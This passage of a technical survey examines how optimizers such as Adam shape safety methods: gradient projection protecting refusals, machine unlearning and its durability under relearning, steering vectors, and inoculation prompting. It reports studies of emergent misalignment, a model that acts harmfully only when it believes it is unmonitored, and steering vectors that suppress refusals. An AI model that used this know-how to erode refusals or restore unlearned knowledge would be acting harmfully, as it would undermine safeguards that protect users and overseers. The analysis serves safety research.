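where the denominator is the overall size of the change. The mean was 0.718 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.015 with GRASP, and no matrix exceeded 0.061. That is a direct measurement on a safety method, and it shows that AdamW did not put much of the pattern back. It agrees with the earlier argument that a leak should usually be small in a large matrix. Full projection also avoids the cancellation that affects partial projection, at least for directions that line up with parameters.

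They explain the remaining leak by momentum and second moments left over from before the projection began. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the two-parameter example leaks with no earlier history at all. LoRA adds another source, because the optimizer trains the adapter's two matrices, $B$ and $A$, rather than their product $\Delta W$. If the program passes $\tilde G$ back to them, a plain SGD step changes the product by approximately

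$$-\eta\,\big(\tilde G A^\top A + B B^\top \tilde G\big)$$

and this can have a component along $uv^\top$ although $\tilde G$ has none. Exact protection would require projecting the change in the product.

A small $\rho$ also doesn't show that the optimizer had no effect on behaviour, because the model could learn the trait through a different pattern. Something like this may have happened with a comparison method that used the same kind of gradient projection but found its direction from labelled answers. The model's misalignment rose from 0.6% after one pass through the insecure-code data to 3.3% after two. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest that the model found new directions for the trait. Leakage through AdamW could also explain the rise, but they report the leak only for GRASP. They did not run GRASP with SGD, with a raw denominator or with projection after the step, so GRASP's success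 doesn't show which placement is best.

### Using projection to protect safety behaviour

Adam's equations don't depend on what a direction represents, so the leak and the cancellation apply equally to a direction that protects refusals. The size of either effect depends on the model, the directions and the data, so the figures from continual learning can't be used to estimate it. Hu and colleagues also measured average scores on different kinds of text, while a safety developer may care about a rare failure that hardly changes an average.

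Protection may matter most when the new gradients overlap with the protected directions. For instance, fine-tuning a model to answer detailed medical questions could produce gradients along the same directions as its refusals of dangerous medical requests. The adaptive method would then weaken the protection, because it is based on the assumption that a model can reuse what it learns across tasks whose gradients overlap. That is sensible when the old and new tasks are two kinds of text, but wrong if the new data is eroding the refusals. Whether this happens in practice is conjecture, but a developer who adopts the adaptive rule should at least set a minimum strength for the protection.

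Researchers have begun to apply projection to alignment. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026), for example, uses it to reduce the loss of general ability that safety training can cause. Some also use it in unlearning, where the gradients for forgetting and retaining conflict. But no experiment appears to have protected a safety behaviour and compared shared denominators, raw denominators and projection after the step with everything else unchanged. Swapping the denominator is a useful control for other methods, but here it needs a companion run with projection after the step, because an update with a raw denominator can also move along protected directions.

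Until such a comparison exists, a developer can measure the leak directly by saving the parameters before and after each step and computing $\|U^\top\Delta\theta\| / \|\Delta\theta\|$, where $\Delta\theta$ is the complete change, including weight decay. For a LoRA adapter, $\Delta\theta$ should be the change in the product $BA$ if the protected directions refer to the full weights. The ratio will be small in any large model, so it should be compared with the ratio from a run with no projection. The developer can also add up the movement along $U$ over the whole run, because small leaks in a constant direction accumulate while random ones largely cancel. Since Ma and colleagues found that a model can lose old answers even when steps satisfy their constraint, the developer should also test the protected behaviour itself at several checkpoints.

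## Unlearning with forget and retain gradients in one optimizer

Gradient projection is meant to keep new training from disturbing what a model already does well. Unlearning is harder because the developer wants to damage one part of the model's knowledge and spare the rest. The forget and retain gradients often differ greatly in size, and they usually pass through the same running averages in the optimizer.

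### An unlearning run

The developer starts with a finished model, a forget set and a retain set, and trains the model a little further to lower

$$L = L_f + \lambda L_r$$

Here $L_r$ is the ordinary loss on the retain set and $\lambda$ is its weight. The forget loss $L_f$ falls as the model forgets, and unlearning methods differ mainly in how they define it. GradDiff uses the ordinary loss with its sign reversed, so training makes the model worse at predicting the forget text. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the forget text as a rejected answer and makes it less probable than it was under the original model.

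Joint training adds the forget and retain gradients and takes one step, while alternating training takes a step on a forget batch and then one on a retain batch. As explained earlier, a constant $\lambda$ cancels out of the update for parameters that get a gradient from only one loss, but most parameters get gradients from both.

### Two gradients, one pair of averages

Suppose forget and retain batches alternate. On one parameter, every forget batch gives a gradient of size 10, and every retain batch gives a gradient of size 1 in the opposite direction. Once $v$ has settled, its square root is

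$$\sqrt{\frac{10^2 + 1^2}{2}} \approx 7.1$$

Without momentum, a forget batch would move the parameter by $10/7.1 = 1.41$ full steps and a retain batch by 0.14. The large forget gradient inflates the shared denominator, so the retain step is about a seventh of what it would be with its own $v$. The ratio between the two steps is still ten to one, as under SGD.

Momentum makes the retain step worse. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, the first moment after a retain batch is

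$$m = \frac{-1 + 0.9 \times 10}{1.9} \approx 4.2$$

which has the sign of the forget gradient. On its own step, the retain batch therefore sees the parameter move 0.59 of a full step in the wrong direction. The retain gradient still has its full effect in the long run, but it arrives mixed with leftover forgetting.

The developer can avoid the mixing by keeping separate averages for the forget and retain objectives. The table gives the parameter's movement in full steps, where positive values mean movement toward forgetting.

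| Averages | Forget step | Retain step | Total per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| $m$ and $v$ both shared | +0.67 | +0.59 | +1.27 |
| Separate $m$, shared $v$ | +1.41 | −0.14 | +1.27 |
| Shared $m$, separate $v$ | +0.48 | +4.21 | +4.69 |
| $m$ and $v$ both separate | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |

Separating only $v$ is the worst choice here, because the optimizer then divides momentum left over from forgetting by the small retain denominator. Separating both momentum and $v$ removes the mixing, but it also changes the balance between the objectives from 10:1 to 1:1, and forgetting stops altogether on this parameter. Comparing one optimizer with two therefore changes the effective weight of each loss as well as the interference, unless the researchers adjust the learning rates to compensate.

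Shared averages also shrink the retain steps when a developer ends the forget updates and continues training on retain data to repair the damage, because $v$ adjusts slowly. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the retain steps in this example are only 0.16 of full size after 300 repair steps, and 0.54 after 3,000. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$, they recover to 0.88 within 100 steps. Resetting the optimizer before the repair phase avoids the problem.

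### What separate optimizers changed in experiments

DualOptim, the method in *DualOptim+*, uses Adam for the forget loss and a second optimizer for the retain loss. The two optimizers take turns updating the same parameters, but each keeps its own running averages. The second optimizer is normally the one used to train the original model.

The researchers tested it mainly on image classifiers. In their most detailed comparison, they used an unlearning method called SFRon to make a network trained with SGD forget a random tenth of its training images. The target was a network retrained from scratch without those images, which reached 94.25% test accuracy. They measured privacy with a membership inference attack, which predicts whether an image was in the training data. The privacy gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the attack's result on the unlearned network and on the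 retrained one.

| Optimizer for forgetting | Optimizer for retaining | Test accuracy | Privacy gap | Average gap | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, shared | SGD, shared | 93.98% | 1.54 | 0.51 | 2.33 |
| Adam, shared | Adam, shared | 94.15% | 5.20 | 1.35 | 1.29 |
| SGD | SGD | 93.93% | 2.22 | 0.80 | 2.05 |
| SGD | Adam | 92.84% | 4.87 | 1.73 | 2.62 |
| Adam | Adam | 94.02% | 1.60 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
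| Adam | SGD | 94.11% | 1.51 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| Lion | SGD | 93.95% | 3.29 | 0.93 | 0.80 |

The average gap covers the privacy result and the accuracies on the forget, retain and test sets. The last column is the average of these four measures' standard deviations across five random forget sets.

Apart from SGD with Adam, the arrangements have similar test accuracy but differ in privacy and in how much results vary between runs. A shared Adam optimizer was steadier than shared SGD but left a much larger privacy gap, and giving each objective its own Adam optimizer removed most of that gap. Shared SGD looks good on average partly because the researchers computed the gaps from the means of the five runs, which let misses in opposite directions cancel out. Its mean accuracy on the forget set was only 0.06 points from the target, but the standard deviation was 3.03.

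Separating the averages halved the variation under Adam but barely reduced it under SGD. This fits poorly with the paper's theory, which proves that separate momentum lowers an upper bound on the variance of the parameters, but only for SGD with momentum, without $v$. The reduction in the bound also comes partly from timing. Shared momentum applies part of each old gradient at every step, while separate momentum applies it only on steps for its own objective, so at any given moment less of each gradient has reached the parameters under separate momentum.

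Another experiment compared sharing both of Adam's averages with separating one or both. The average gap was 1.35 with both shared, 1.53 or 1.56 with only one separated, depending on which, and 0.55 with both separated. This fits the worked example, in which separating only one average either makes the retain step tiny or sends it in the wrong direction.

A simpler change, raising shared SGD's momentum from 0.9 to 0.99, also cut the variation from 2.33 to 0.53. This was lower than DualOptim's 0.66, but the average gap rose to 1.12. The benefit of two optimizers also depends on the unlearning method. With SCRUB, using two Adam optimizers instead of one reduced the average gap from 2.33 to 0.88 but left the variation almost unchanged, at 0.38 compared with 0.36.

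For language models, the most useful comparison used Phi-1.5, which has 1.3 billion parameters, and TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. When the model had to forget a tenth of the authors, its forgetting score was 0.60 with joint training, 0.66 with alternating training and a shared optimizer, and 0.72 with alternating training and two optimizers. Its scores for retained ability were 0.461, 0.459, and 0.442, respectively. Alternation alone therefore accounted for half of the improvement in forgetting. When the model had to forget only 1% of the authors, alternation alone accounted for almost none of it.

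Developers who use two optimizers still have to balance the forget and retain objectives, but they do so through the learning rates. In the DualOptim runs on Llama 2 7B, the forget learning rate was about seven or eight times lower than the retain learning rate. For one method on Phi-1.5, the settings also multiply the forget loss by 0.1, which should have almost no effect because that loss has its own Adam optimizer.

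### Single and dual AdamW at matched forgetting

Choi, Yang and Park (2026) provide a second comparison on TOFU in *SAUL*. They tuned every method to nearly complete forgetting, then compared how much knowledge the model retained. Their main score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy, as judged by GPT-5.1, in three areas: the invented authors it should retain, real authors, and general facts.

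| Model | Authors to forget | Original model | One AdamW | Two AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 1% | 81.9 | 48.0 | 61.9 |
| | 10% | 80.9 | 50.9 | 67.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 1% | 89.9 | 71.6 | 72.9 |
| | 5% | 89.9 | 69.2 | 74.5 |
| | 10% | 89.7 | 73.1 | 74.5 |

Separate optimizers preserved much more knowledge in the smaller model, but only one to five points more in the larger one. This comparison is fairer than most because it matches the amount of forgetting. It does not show how much of the gain comes from less interference and how much from better-balanced step sizes, and the paper's tables of final settings list learning rates only for the dual-optimizer version.

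Other details can matter as much as the number of optimizers. SAUL uses two AdamW optimizers and scored 76.9 on the smaller model with 10% of authors to forget. A version that kept both optimizers but removed SAUL's control of the forget loss and its special forget-side gradient scored 52.3, close to the single optimizer's score.

### Brakes that Adam can release

Some unlearning methods reduce the forget gradient as the model forgets, so that training doesn't do needless damage. Adam can undo this.

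SAUL does it with a multiplier. The developer chooses a target $\alpha$ for the ordinary loss on the forget set, and after each batch the program updates

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \mu\,(\alpha - \text{forget loss})\big)$$

where $\mu$ is a small constant. (This $\lambda$ weights the forget gradient, unlike the one above.) The multiplier grows while the loss is below target and shrinks once it is above. The program multiplies the forget gradient by $\lambda$ and passes it to the forget optimizer. But that optimizer receives no other gradients, so AdamW largely cancels $\lambda$ whenever it changes slowly. The clearest remaining effect comes when $\lambda$ reaches zero, because the program then skips the forget optimizer altogether. SAUL's controller may therefore work mostly as an on-off switch. Choi and colleagues found that adding the controller usually preserved more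 knowledge, and a run with a plain switch would show whether the gradual part contributes anything.

NPO has a brake in its loss. Let $r$ be the probability of a forget passage under the current model divided by its probability under the original one. NPO multiplies the passage's gradient by

$$w = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ is a setting of the method, unrelated to Adam's decay rates. At the start $r = 1$ and $w = 1$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a fall of 50 in the passage's log-probability reduces $w$ to about 0.013. Under SGD, forgetting then almost stops. Under a shared Adam optimizer, the retain gradients keep $v$ from collapsing, and much of the brake survives. With separate optimizers, the forget state sees only the shrinking gradients, and its steps can return towards full size.

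Whether this happens during a run depends on the run's length and on $\beta_2$. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, Adam's corrected $v$ in a run of 150 steps is close to a plain average over the whole run, so the large early gradients still contribute to it and the brake keeps working. In a run of several thousand steps, or with $\beta_2 = 0.95$, the brake could fail. None of the experiments above measured this, but a developer can check by logging the size of the forget step alongside $w$.

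### Projecting the forget gradient

Another way to reduce interference is to change the forget gradient instead of the optimizer. In *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compute gradients on a small retain batch and remove the part of the forget gradient that lies along them. They added this step to eight existing methods.

When Llama 3.2 3B was trained to forget 1% of TOFU's authors with SimNPO, a relative of NPO, the projection lowered the extraction strength of the forgotten text from 0.39 to 0.17. Extraction strength measures how easily a prompt can make the model reproduce a text. The extraction strength of the retained text rose slightly, from 0.75 to 0.78. Changing the gradient can therefore make a large difference even when the optimizer stays the same, so an improvement in unlearning isn't always due to the optimizer.

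The projection does not always help forgetting. Adding it to a method called WGA on the same task raised the extraction strength of the forgotten text from 0.08 to 0.12. On a test of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, it lowered SimNPO's accuracy only from 41.9% to 41.8%. Guessing would give about 25%.

Zhou and colleagues designed the projection with Adam in mind. They prove that the retain loss stays level, to first order, if the step is at right angles to the retain gradients under a measure of angle that depends on the optimizer. For Adam, their appendix weights each parameter by $1/\hat v$, ignoring epsilon. This seems to be the wrong power. If $r$ is now the retain gradient, $\tilde g$ the projected forget gradient, and Adam divides $\tilde g$ by $\sqrt{\hat v}$, the retain loss stays level when

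$$\sum_i \frac{r_i\,\tilde g_i}{\sqrt{\hat v_i}} = 0$$

whereas their definition requires the same sum with $\hat v_i$ in the denominator. Take $r = (1, 1)$ and $\sqrt{\hat v} = (1, 2)$. Their condition allows $\tilde g = (1, -4)$, which Adam turns into a step proportional to $(1, -2)$, and that step changes the retain loss. The correct condition gives $(1, -2)$ before Adam and $(1, -1)$ after, which leaves it level. Momentum and the forget gradient's own effect on $v$ would disturb the result further. The measured gains stand regardless, but they are evidence for the procedure and not for the theorem.

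### Downgrading the optimizer

The comparisons so far cover how well a model forgets and what it keeps, but not whether the forgetting lasts. Unlearning methods often suppress knowledge without removing it, and relearning or even compressing the weights can bring it back.

*Downgrade to Upgrade* studies how the optimizer affects this. The paper ranks optimizers by "grade", meaning how much information about the loss they use. Second-order methods such as Sophia, which estimate curvature, have the highest grade. Adam comes next, followed by versions that compress the update, such as 8-bit Adam. SignSGD and signAdam compress it to one bit and keep only the sign of the gradient or of its running average:

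$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\operatorname{sign}(m_t)$$

At the bottom are zeroth-order methods, which compute no gradient at all. They nudge all the weights in a random direction $u_i$, measure how the loss changes, and build an estimate from $q$ such trials:

$$\hat\nabla L(\theta) = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\frac{L(\theta+\mu u_i) - L(\theta-\mu u_i)}{2\mu}\,u_i$$

Here $\mu$ is the size of the nudge.

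The main tests used MUSE, a benchmark in which 7-billion-parameter models must forget either the Harry Potter books or a set of BBC news articles. The researchers applied GradDiff or NPO to unlearn the material, then either rounded the weights to 4 bits or tested relearning by training the model for 100 steps on part of the forget set. They also ran relearning tests on TOFU and on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. The table gives the MUSE results for Adam and the two sign-based optimizers.

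| Task and method | Optimizer | Verbatim recall after 4-bit rounding | Forget-set knowledge after relearning | Retained knowledge before either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books, NPO | Adam | 48.5 | 34.8 | 53.7 |
| | signSGD | 15.6 | 20.6 | 44.5 |
| | signAdam | 30.7 | 25.8 | 35.9 |
| Books, GradDiff | Adam | 60.5 | 31.6 | 46.0 |
| | signSGD | 36.5 | 29.2 | 36.7 |
| | signAdam | 23.9 | 26.1 | 25.3 |
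| News, NPO | Adam | 34.0 | 50.0 | 43.4 |
| | signSGD | 29.4 | 47.5 | 37.4 |
| | signAdam | 14.4 | 35.3 | 42.3 |
| News, GradDiff | Adam | 26.2 | 48.2 | 46.0 |
| | signSGD | 27.2 | 49.5 | 26.4 |
| | signAdam | 11.8 | 43.1 | 35.8 |

Lower is better in the first two columns. SignAdam resisted rounding much better than Adam in all four settings, and signSGD did so in the two Books settings. The gains against relearning were smaller, and the paper calls them occasional. But in all eight comparisons, the sign-based optimizer left the model with less of the knowledge it was supposed to keep. Some of the added durability could come from heavier unlearning, which Adam might match with a higher learning rate or a lower weight on the retain loss.

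The zeroth-order method removed less forget-set knowledge at first, but among the non-hybrid optimizers it had the least after relearning. With NPO on Books, forget-set knowledge fell from 23.9 to 16.4 during relearning, even though relearning trains the model on the forgotten material. Retained knowledge also fell, from 36.6 to 21.1, while after Adam unlearning it fell only from 53.7 to 51.0. Both kinds of knowledge fell in all four settings. Relearning seems to have damaged these models, and a damaged model scores well on a test that measures only how little forget-set knowledge remains.

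The researchers also built a hybrid that alternates blocks of Adam steps with blocks of zeroth-order steps, ending with a zeroth-order block. On Books, it reduced every measure of forget-set memory to zero, and all of them stayed there after both rounding and relearning. Before those tests, its retained knowledge was as high as Adam's. On News with NPO, forget-set knowledge after relearning was 32.0, compared with 50.0 for Adam. These are the paper's best results, but the hybrid also had higher learning rates, up to $5 \times 10^{-5}$ against $10^{-5}$ for Adam, and its own schedule of up to 1,000 steps. On Books with NPO, the hybrid's model scored 28.4 and 23.5 on two general multiple-choice tests where guessing gives about 25. Adam's model was not much better, at 31.0 and 27.3, while the original model had scored 50.0 and 37.3.

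### Could sign-based steps make forgetting last?

The paper attributes the sign-based results to one-bit compression acting as a "denoiser" that maps disturbed weights back to the same values. This doesn't fit the update rule, because the optimizer compresses the step rather than the weight. The steps are also far smaller than the gaps between 4-bit values, so nothing keeps the weights at the same values when someone rounds or retrains them.

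The explanation is more plausible for the zeroth-order method. On average, its estimate equals the gradient of a smoothed loss, which is the loss averaged over small random changes to the weights. Lowering that loss favours forgetting that survives such changes. The researchers also suggest that the method ends up in a different basin, or low-lying region of the loss, from Adam. In support, they averaged the weights of pairs of unlearned models in varying proportions. Mixtures of Adam and sign-based models behaved like the originals, while mixtures of Adam and zeroth-order models did not. But if sign-based models share a basin with Adam models, a different basin cannot explain why the sign-based models are more durable.

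A simpler possible explanation is that signAdam moves weights further than Adam does, so rounding erases less of the effect of unlearning. If a parameter's gradient averages 1 with a standard deviation of 5, Adam moves the parameter by about 0.20 of a full step on average. SignAdam takes the sign of a running average, in which much of the noise has cancelled, and moves the parameter by about 0.62 of a full step if the noise is normally distributed. At the same learning rate, signAdam thus moves the weight about three times as far. If 4-bit values lie 0.01 apart, a weight that unlearning has moved by 0.001 has a one in ten chance of rounding to a different value than before, and one that has moved by 0.003 has a three in ten chance.

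The same calculation gives 0.16 for signSGD without momentum, slightly less than for Adam, so distance does not explain why signSGD also did well on Books. One conjecture is that sign-based steps spread the change over more weights, so that a short relearning run has more to reverse, but Adam already spreads its steps widely.

The experiments also do not show that the benefit comes from discarding gradient size. Adam already ignores absolute size, so comparing it with signSGD only tests the effect of losing Adam's information about how consistent each gradient is. Testing the effect of discarding size would require a comparison with plain SGD, which the paper leaves out. The learning rates would also need to be tuned so that all the optimizers match on forgetting and retention before the weights are perturbed.

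### Testing durability with several relearning optimizers

*Downgrade to Upgrade* varies the unlearning optimizer but doesn't name the one used for relearning, which can matter just as much. Suppose an unlearning method leaves a model whose gradients on the forgotten text are a hundred times smaller than usual. Relearning with plain SGD at a fixed learning rate would take about a hundred times as many steps. Adam rescales updates by gradient size, so a uniform reduction cancels and relearning could be as fast as usual. A test that used only SGD would make the protection look strong even if Adam could restore the knowledge quickly.

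The error can also go in the opposite direction. A new Adam optimizer starts with its running averages at zero, so its first step moves every parameter by nearly the full learning rate, however small the gradient, provided it is well above epsilon. In a fragile model, a few such steps may cause general damage and lower every score, as may have happened to the zeroth-order models. SGD would move parameters with small gradients much less.

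A published relearning time, such as the 350 steps SGTM's model needed to regain its biology loss, therefore depends on both the model and the training set-up. To claim that forgetting is durable in general, researchers should repeat the test with at least SGD with momentum and AdamW, and preferably a sign-based optimizer. Each needs its own learning-rate search, since a badly tuned optimizer makes any model look durable. The relevant result is the fastest recovery across these optimizers, because an outsider who fine-tunes the model can choose which one to use.

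The score after a single fixed number of steps can also mislead, so it is better to report the whole curve. Two reference models help interpret it. A model trained without the forget set shows how fast a model learns the material for the first time. The original model, trained further in the same way, shows how much damage the extra training does by itself. Benchmarks of invented facts, such as TOFU, allow these tests without restoring anything dangerous.

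| Result of the relearning tests | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Slow under SGD, fast under Adam | The knowledge is still there, behind small gradients |
| Fast under every optimizer | Unlearning suppressed the knowledge but did not remove it |
| About as slow as a model that never saw the data, with retained knowledge steady | The best evidence of removal |
| Slow everywhere, with retained knowledge falling | The test is damaging the model |
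| Methods rank differently under different relearning optimizers | The results support no general ranking |

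## Training steering vectors and steering during fine-tuning

A steering vector acts on a model's activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next, whereas masking, projection and unlearning act on its weights. Researchers may train the vector by gradient descent with the weights frozen, in which case Adam affects the vector's length and direction. Or they may add a fixed vector while they fine-tune the weights, in which case Adam affects how the weights change in response.

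As the first section explained, a vector computed as a difference between average activations depends only on the model and the texts, not on an optimizer. Adding more texts soon stops changing it much. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), for most datasets, vectors computed from 100 pairs of activations had a cosine above 0.9 with a vector computed from 500 pairs. (A cosine of 1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.) The smaller samples were drawn from the same 500 pairs, so vectors computed from new texts would probably agree slightly less.

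### How Adam sets a vector's length

To train a vector $s$, a researcher freezes the model, adds $s$ to the activations at one layer, and adjusts $s$ until a chosen text becomes more probable. *COLD-Steer* (2026) lists the need for hyperparameter tuning as one drawback of this method. Under Adam, the vector's length depends largely on two of those hyperparameters, the learning rate and the number of steps.

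On the first step, the corrected averages are $\hat m = g$ and $\hat v = g^2$, so coordinate $i$ of the vector changes by

$$-\eta\,\frac{g_i}{|g_i|+\epsilon} \approx -\eta\,\operatorname{sign}(g_i)$$

Every coordinate moves up or down by the learning rate $\eta$, so a step in $d$ coordinates has length $\eta\sqrt{d}$, regardless of the gradient's length. For 4,096 coordinates and a learning rate of $10^{-3}$, the step length is $0.001 \times 64 = 0.064$.

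After the first step, the vector's growth depends on how steady the gradient is. A vector trained on a single example gets no noise from changing batches, so its gradient can keep the same signs for many steps. While the gradient stays steady, the vector's length after $T$ steps is about $T\eta\sqrt{d}$, or 6.4 after 100 steps in this example. Growth slows once gradient coordinates start to change sign or the gradient shrinks. A longer vector may therefore reflect only longer training, a higher learning rate or a wider model.

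The vector's starting point can matter as much. *Letting Tutor Personas Speak Up for LLMs* (2026) starts from a random vector whose coordinates have a standard deviation of 0.5. With 4,096 coordinates, the vector has a length of about 32, and at a learning rate of $10^{-3}$ Adam would need 500 steps in a constant direction to move it that far. After a shorter run, much of the final vector could be noise from the starting vector. The method rescales the vector at inference, so its trained length has little meaning.

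### How Adam turns a vector

Taking signs also changes the direction. The cosine between a gradient and its own signs is

$$\cos\big(g, \operatorname{sign}(g)\big) = \frac{\sum_i |g_i|}{\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}}$$

Suppose the coordinates follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The average of $|g_i|$ is then $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, so the numerator is about $d\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$. The denominator is about $\sqrt{d}\cdot\sigma\sqrt{d} = d\sigma$. Dividing leaves

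$$\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$$

which is an angle of about 37 degrees. Adam's first step and SGD's first step would differ by that much, however many coordinates there are.

The cosine between Adam's step and the direction in which the loss falls fastest is lower when a few gradient coordinates dominate, because taking the sign gives them no more weight than the rest. If 4,095 coordinates have size 1 and one has size 100, the cosine is 0.55. If that one has size 1,000, the cosine is 0.08, and the two directions are nearly perpendicular.

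Signs also make two related vectors look less alike. If the gradients from two training examples have normally distributed coordinates and a cosine of $\rho$, a coordinate has the same sign in both with probability $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$. The cosine between the two sign vectors is therefore

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\rho$$

A cosine of 0.9 between the gradients becomes 0.71 between the first Adam steps, and 0.5 becomes 0.33. These values are exact only for the first step. If the loss had a single minimum and training ran long enough, both optimizers would reach it.

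### Vectors trained on a single example

Steering vectors do not seem to have a single best solution, which makes them hard to compare. In *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, Jacob Dunefsky trained four single-example vectors on a 14-billion-parameter coding model, each to make it write a particular piece of malicious code. When combined with a second vector that suppressed refusals, each one also made the model's answers to unrelated questions more harmful. The four vectors were only weakly similar, with cosines between 0.217 and 0.374 and a median of 0.272, though chance would give only about 0.014 in a space with 5,120 coordinates.

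The post calls the training "gradient descent" and doesn't name the optimizer. If it was Adam, and the vectors were still close to their first steps, a cosine of 0.272 between them would correspond to a cosine of about 0.41 between the underlying gradients. The optimizer could then explain part of the low similarity, but the gradients would still be far from parallel.

*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* reports a much lower cosine, 0.04, between a direction learned by a very small LoRA adapter and a difference of mean activations at the same layer. Both directions made the model misaligned. A drop in similarity from 1 to 0.80 is far too small to explain this result. The researchers found evidence that both directions may contain the relevant one along with a lot of noise.

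Behaviour cannot show which steering vector is the right one. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found, in two models and for five traits, that vectors pointing in clearly different directions could have the same effect on behaviour. Two optimizers might therefore produce vectors that work equally well despite having low cosine similarity. Low similarity would not be evidence of a harmful optimizer effect, but it would be a reason not to treat either vector as the model's own representation of a trait.

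Differences in length make it harder to compare how well vectors work. In an earlier post, *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?*, Dunefsky used a model trained to choose harmful actions only when the prompt implied that nobody was monitoring it. The best vector, trained on a single prompt where the model chose a harmless action, induced harmful choices on 93.4% of such prompts. Subtracting it induced harmless choices on 83.4% of the prompts where the model normally chose harmful actions. Results varied with the training example, but the median vector among those of length 15 did well. At 0.064 per step, Adam would take at least 235 steps to reach a length of 15 from zero.

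In another experiment, Dunefsky trained 24 vectors to suppress refusals, all with the same hyperparameters. The best one got a small model to comply with 96.9% of harmful requests in a standard test, but only three exceeded 70%. With SGD and shared hyperparameters, examples with larger gradients would tend to produce longer vectors, so some of the variation in compliance would come from length alone. Adam removes most of this effect. A fair comparison between optimizers would rescale all the vectors to the same length, test each at several strengths, and report the starting vector, learning rate and step count.

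### Outlier channels

Adam treats each coordinate separately, which matters more when the coordinates of a model's activations differ from one another. In most language models, a few coordinates of the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, have values many times larger than the rest on almost any text. These coordinates are called outlier channels, and they seem to result largely from Adam itself.

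Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, trained transformers with 130 million parameters using several optimizers. They measured outliers with kurtosis:

$$\frac{E[(x-\mu)^4]}{\big(E[(x-\mu)^2]\big)^2}$$

where $x$ runs over the channels at one position in the text and $\mu$ is their mean. Normally distributed values give 3, and a few extreme values push it much higher.

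| Optimizer | Kurtosis | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 432.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | 70.5 | 302.2 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | 5.0 | 17.8 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | 3.2 | 13.1 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 43.5 | 26.8 |

The SGD models trained eight times longer than the others. SGD with momentum produced a slightly better model than Adam, with almost no outliers, so poor training does not explain the lack of outliers. *S2D* (2026) describes an earlier study that found the same pattern: excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed much lower with SGD.

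Kaul and colleagues designed OrthoAdam, which isolates the cause better. It multiplies each gradient by a fixed random rotation, runs Adam on the result, and rotates the step back. It still divides by a second moment, but not along the model's own coordinates. With the same amount of training, it reached nearly the same perplexity as Adam without the outliers.

*An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) gives the theory behind this. One can rotate a transformer's residual stream and adjust the surrounding weights so that its outputs stay the same. If the original and rotated versions then train on the same data with SGD, their outputs stay identical throughout. With Adam they drift apart, because Adam rescales each coordinate of the update separately, which gives a different result in the rotated version. Training with Adam can therefore favor some channels over others, while nothing in SGD's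 update rule does.

Adam is one cause of outliers, and the model's architecture is another. All the models in the table used a modified attention function and a normalization layer with one scale for all channels. When Kaul and colleagues put back a normalization layer with a separate scale for each channel, kurtosis under OrthoAdam rose to 381. With the standard attention function, it was 323. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) also found that both normalization and Adam contributed to outliers in a small image classifier. Normalization raised kurtosis under either optimizer, and Adam always produced more outliers than SGD. SGD trained as fast as Adam on that task, so longer training does not explain the difference.

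Outlier channels distort any steering strength set relative to the size of the activations. Suppose 4,095 channels have values around 1 and one has a value of 1,000. The activation vector has a length of about 1,002, nearly all of it from the outlier. A steering vector with a tenth of that length, spread evenly over the coordinates, changes each by about 1.6, which is larger than the ordinary values but tiny relative to the outlier. A vector trained with Adam starts out spread evenly like this. A difference of means can have the opposite problem, because a small relative change in the outlier channel may dominate it. Anyone who steers along single coordinates, or compares vectors coordinate by coordinate, should check for outliers first.

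These findings may not carry over to models pretrained with other optimizers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* reports that GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 were pretrained with Muon. Evidence on Muon is limited. In *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), models fine-tuned with Muon had lower activation kurtosis than models fine-tuned with Adam on four of eight benchmarks, higher on two, and about the same on the other two. Fine-tuning starts from a model that may already have outliers, so these results provide little evidence about how pretraining with Muon would create them.

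### Steering and prompting during fine-tuning

In preventative steering, the developer computes a vector $s$ for the unwanted trait, usually as a difference of means, and adds it at one layer throughout fine-tuning:

$$\tilde h = h + a\,s$$

Here $h$ is the layer's normal output and $a$ is the steering strength. Fine-tuning updates only the weights, and the developer removes the vector afterwards. Steering the model towards evil during training is meant to keep it from becoming evil, because the weights may not need to learn a trait that the vector already supplies.

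Inoculation prompting does something similar with instructions in the prompt. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before each one. When the instruction was removed after training, the model answered new questions in English, often still in capitals. In other tests, training with an instruction that described the model as a malicious, evil assistant greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, although the models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data. Prompts on irrelevant subjects did not work.

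Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the trait less surprising and so reduces the "optimization pressure" on the model to change. Inoculation adapters apply the same idea with trainable weights instead of a prompt. Reduced pressure could mean that the weights move more slowly towards the same end point, or that the end point is closer. Adam can cancel a slowdown by enlarging small gradients, but it can't cancel a closer end point, because once the gradients average zero, the average step is also zero, whatever Adam divides them by.

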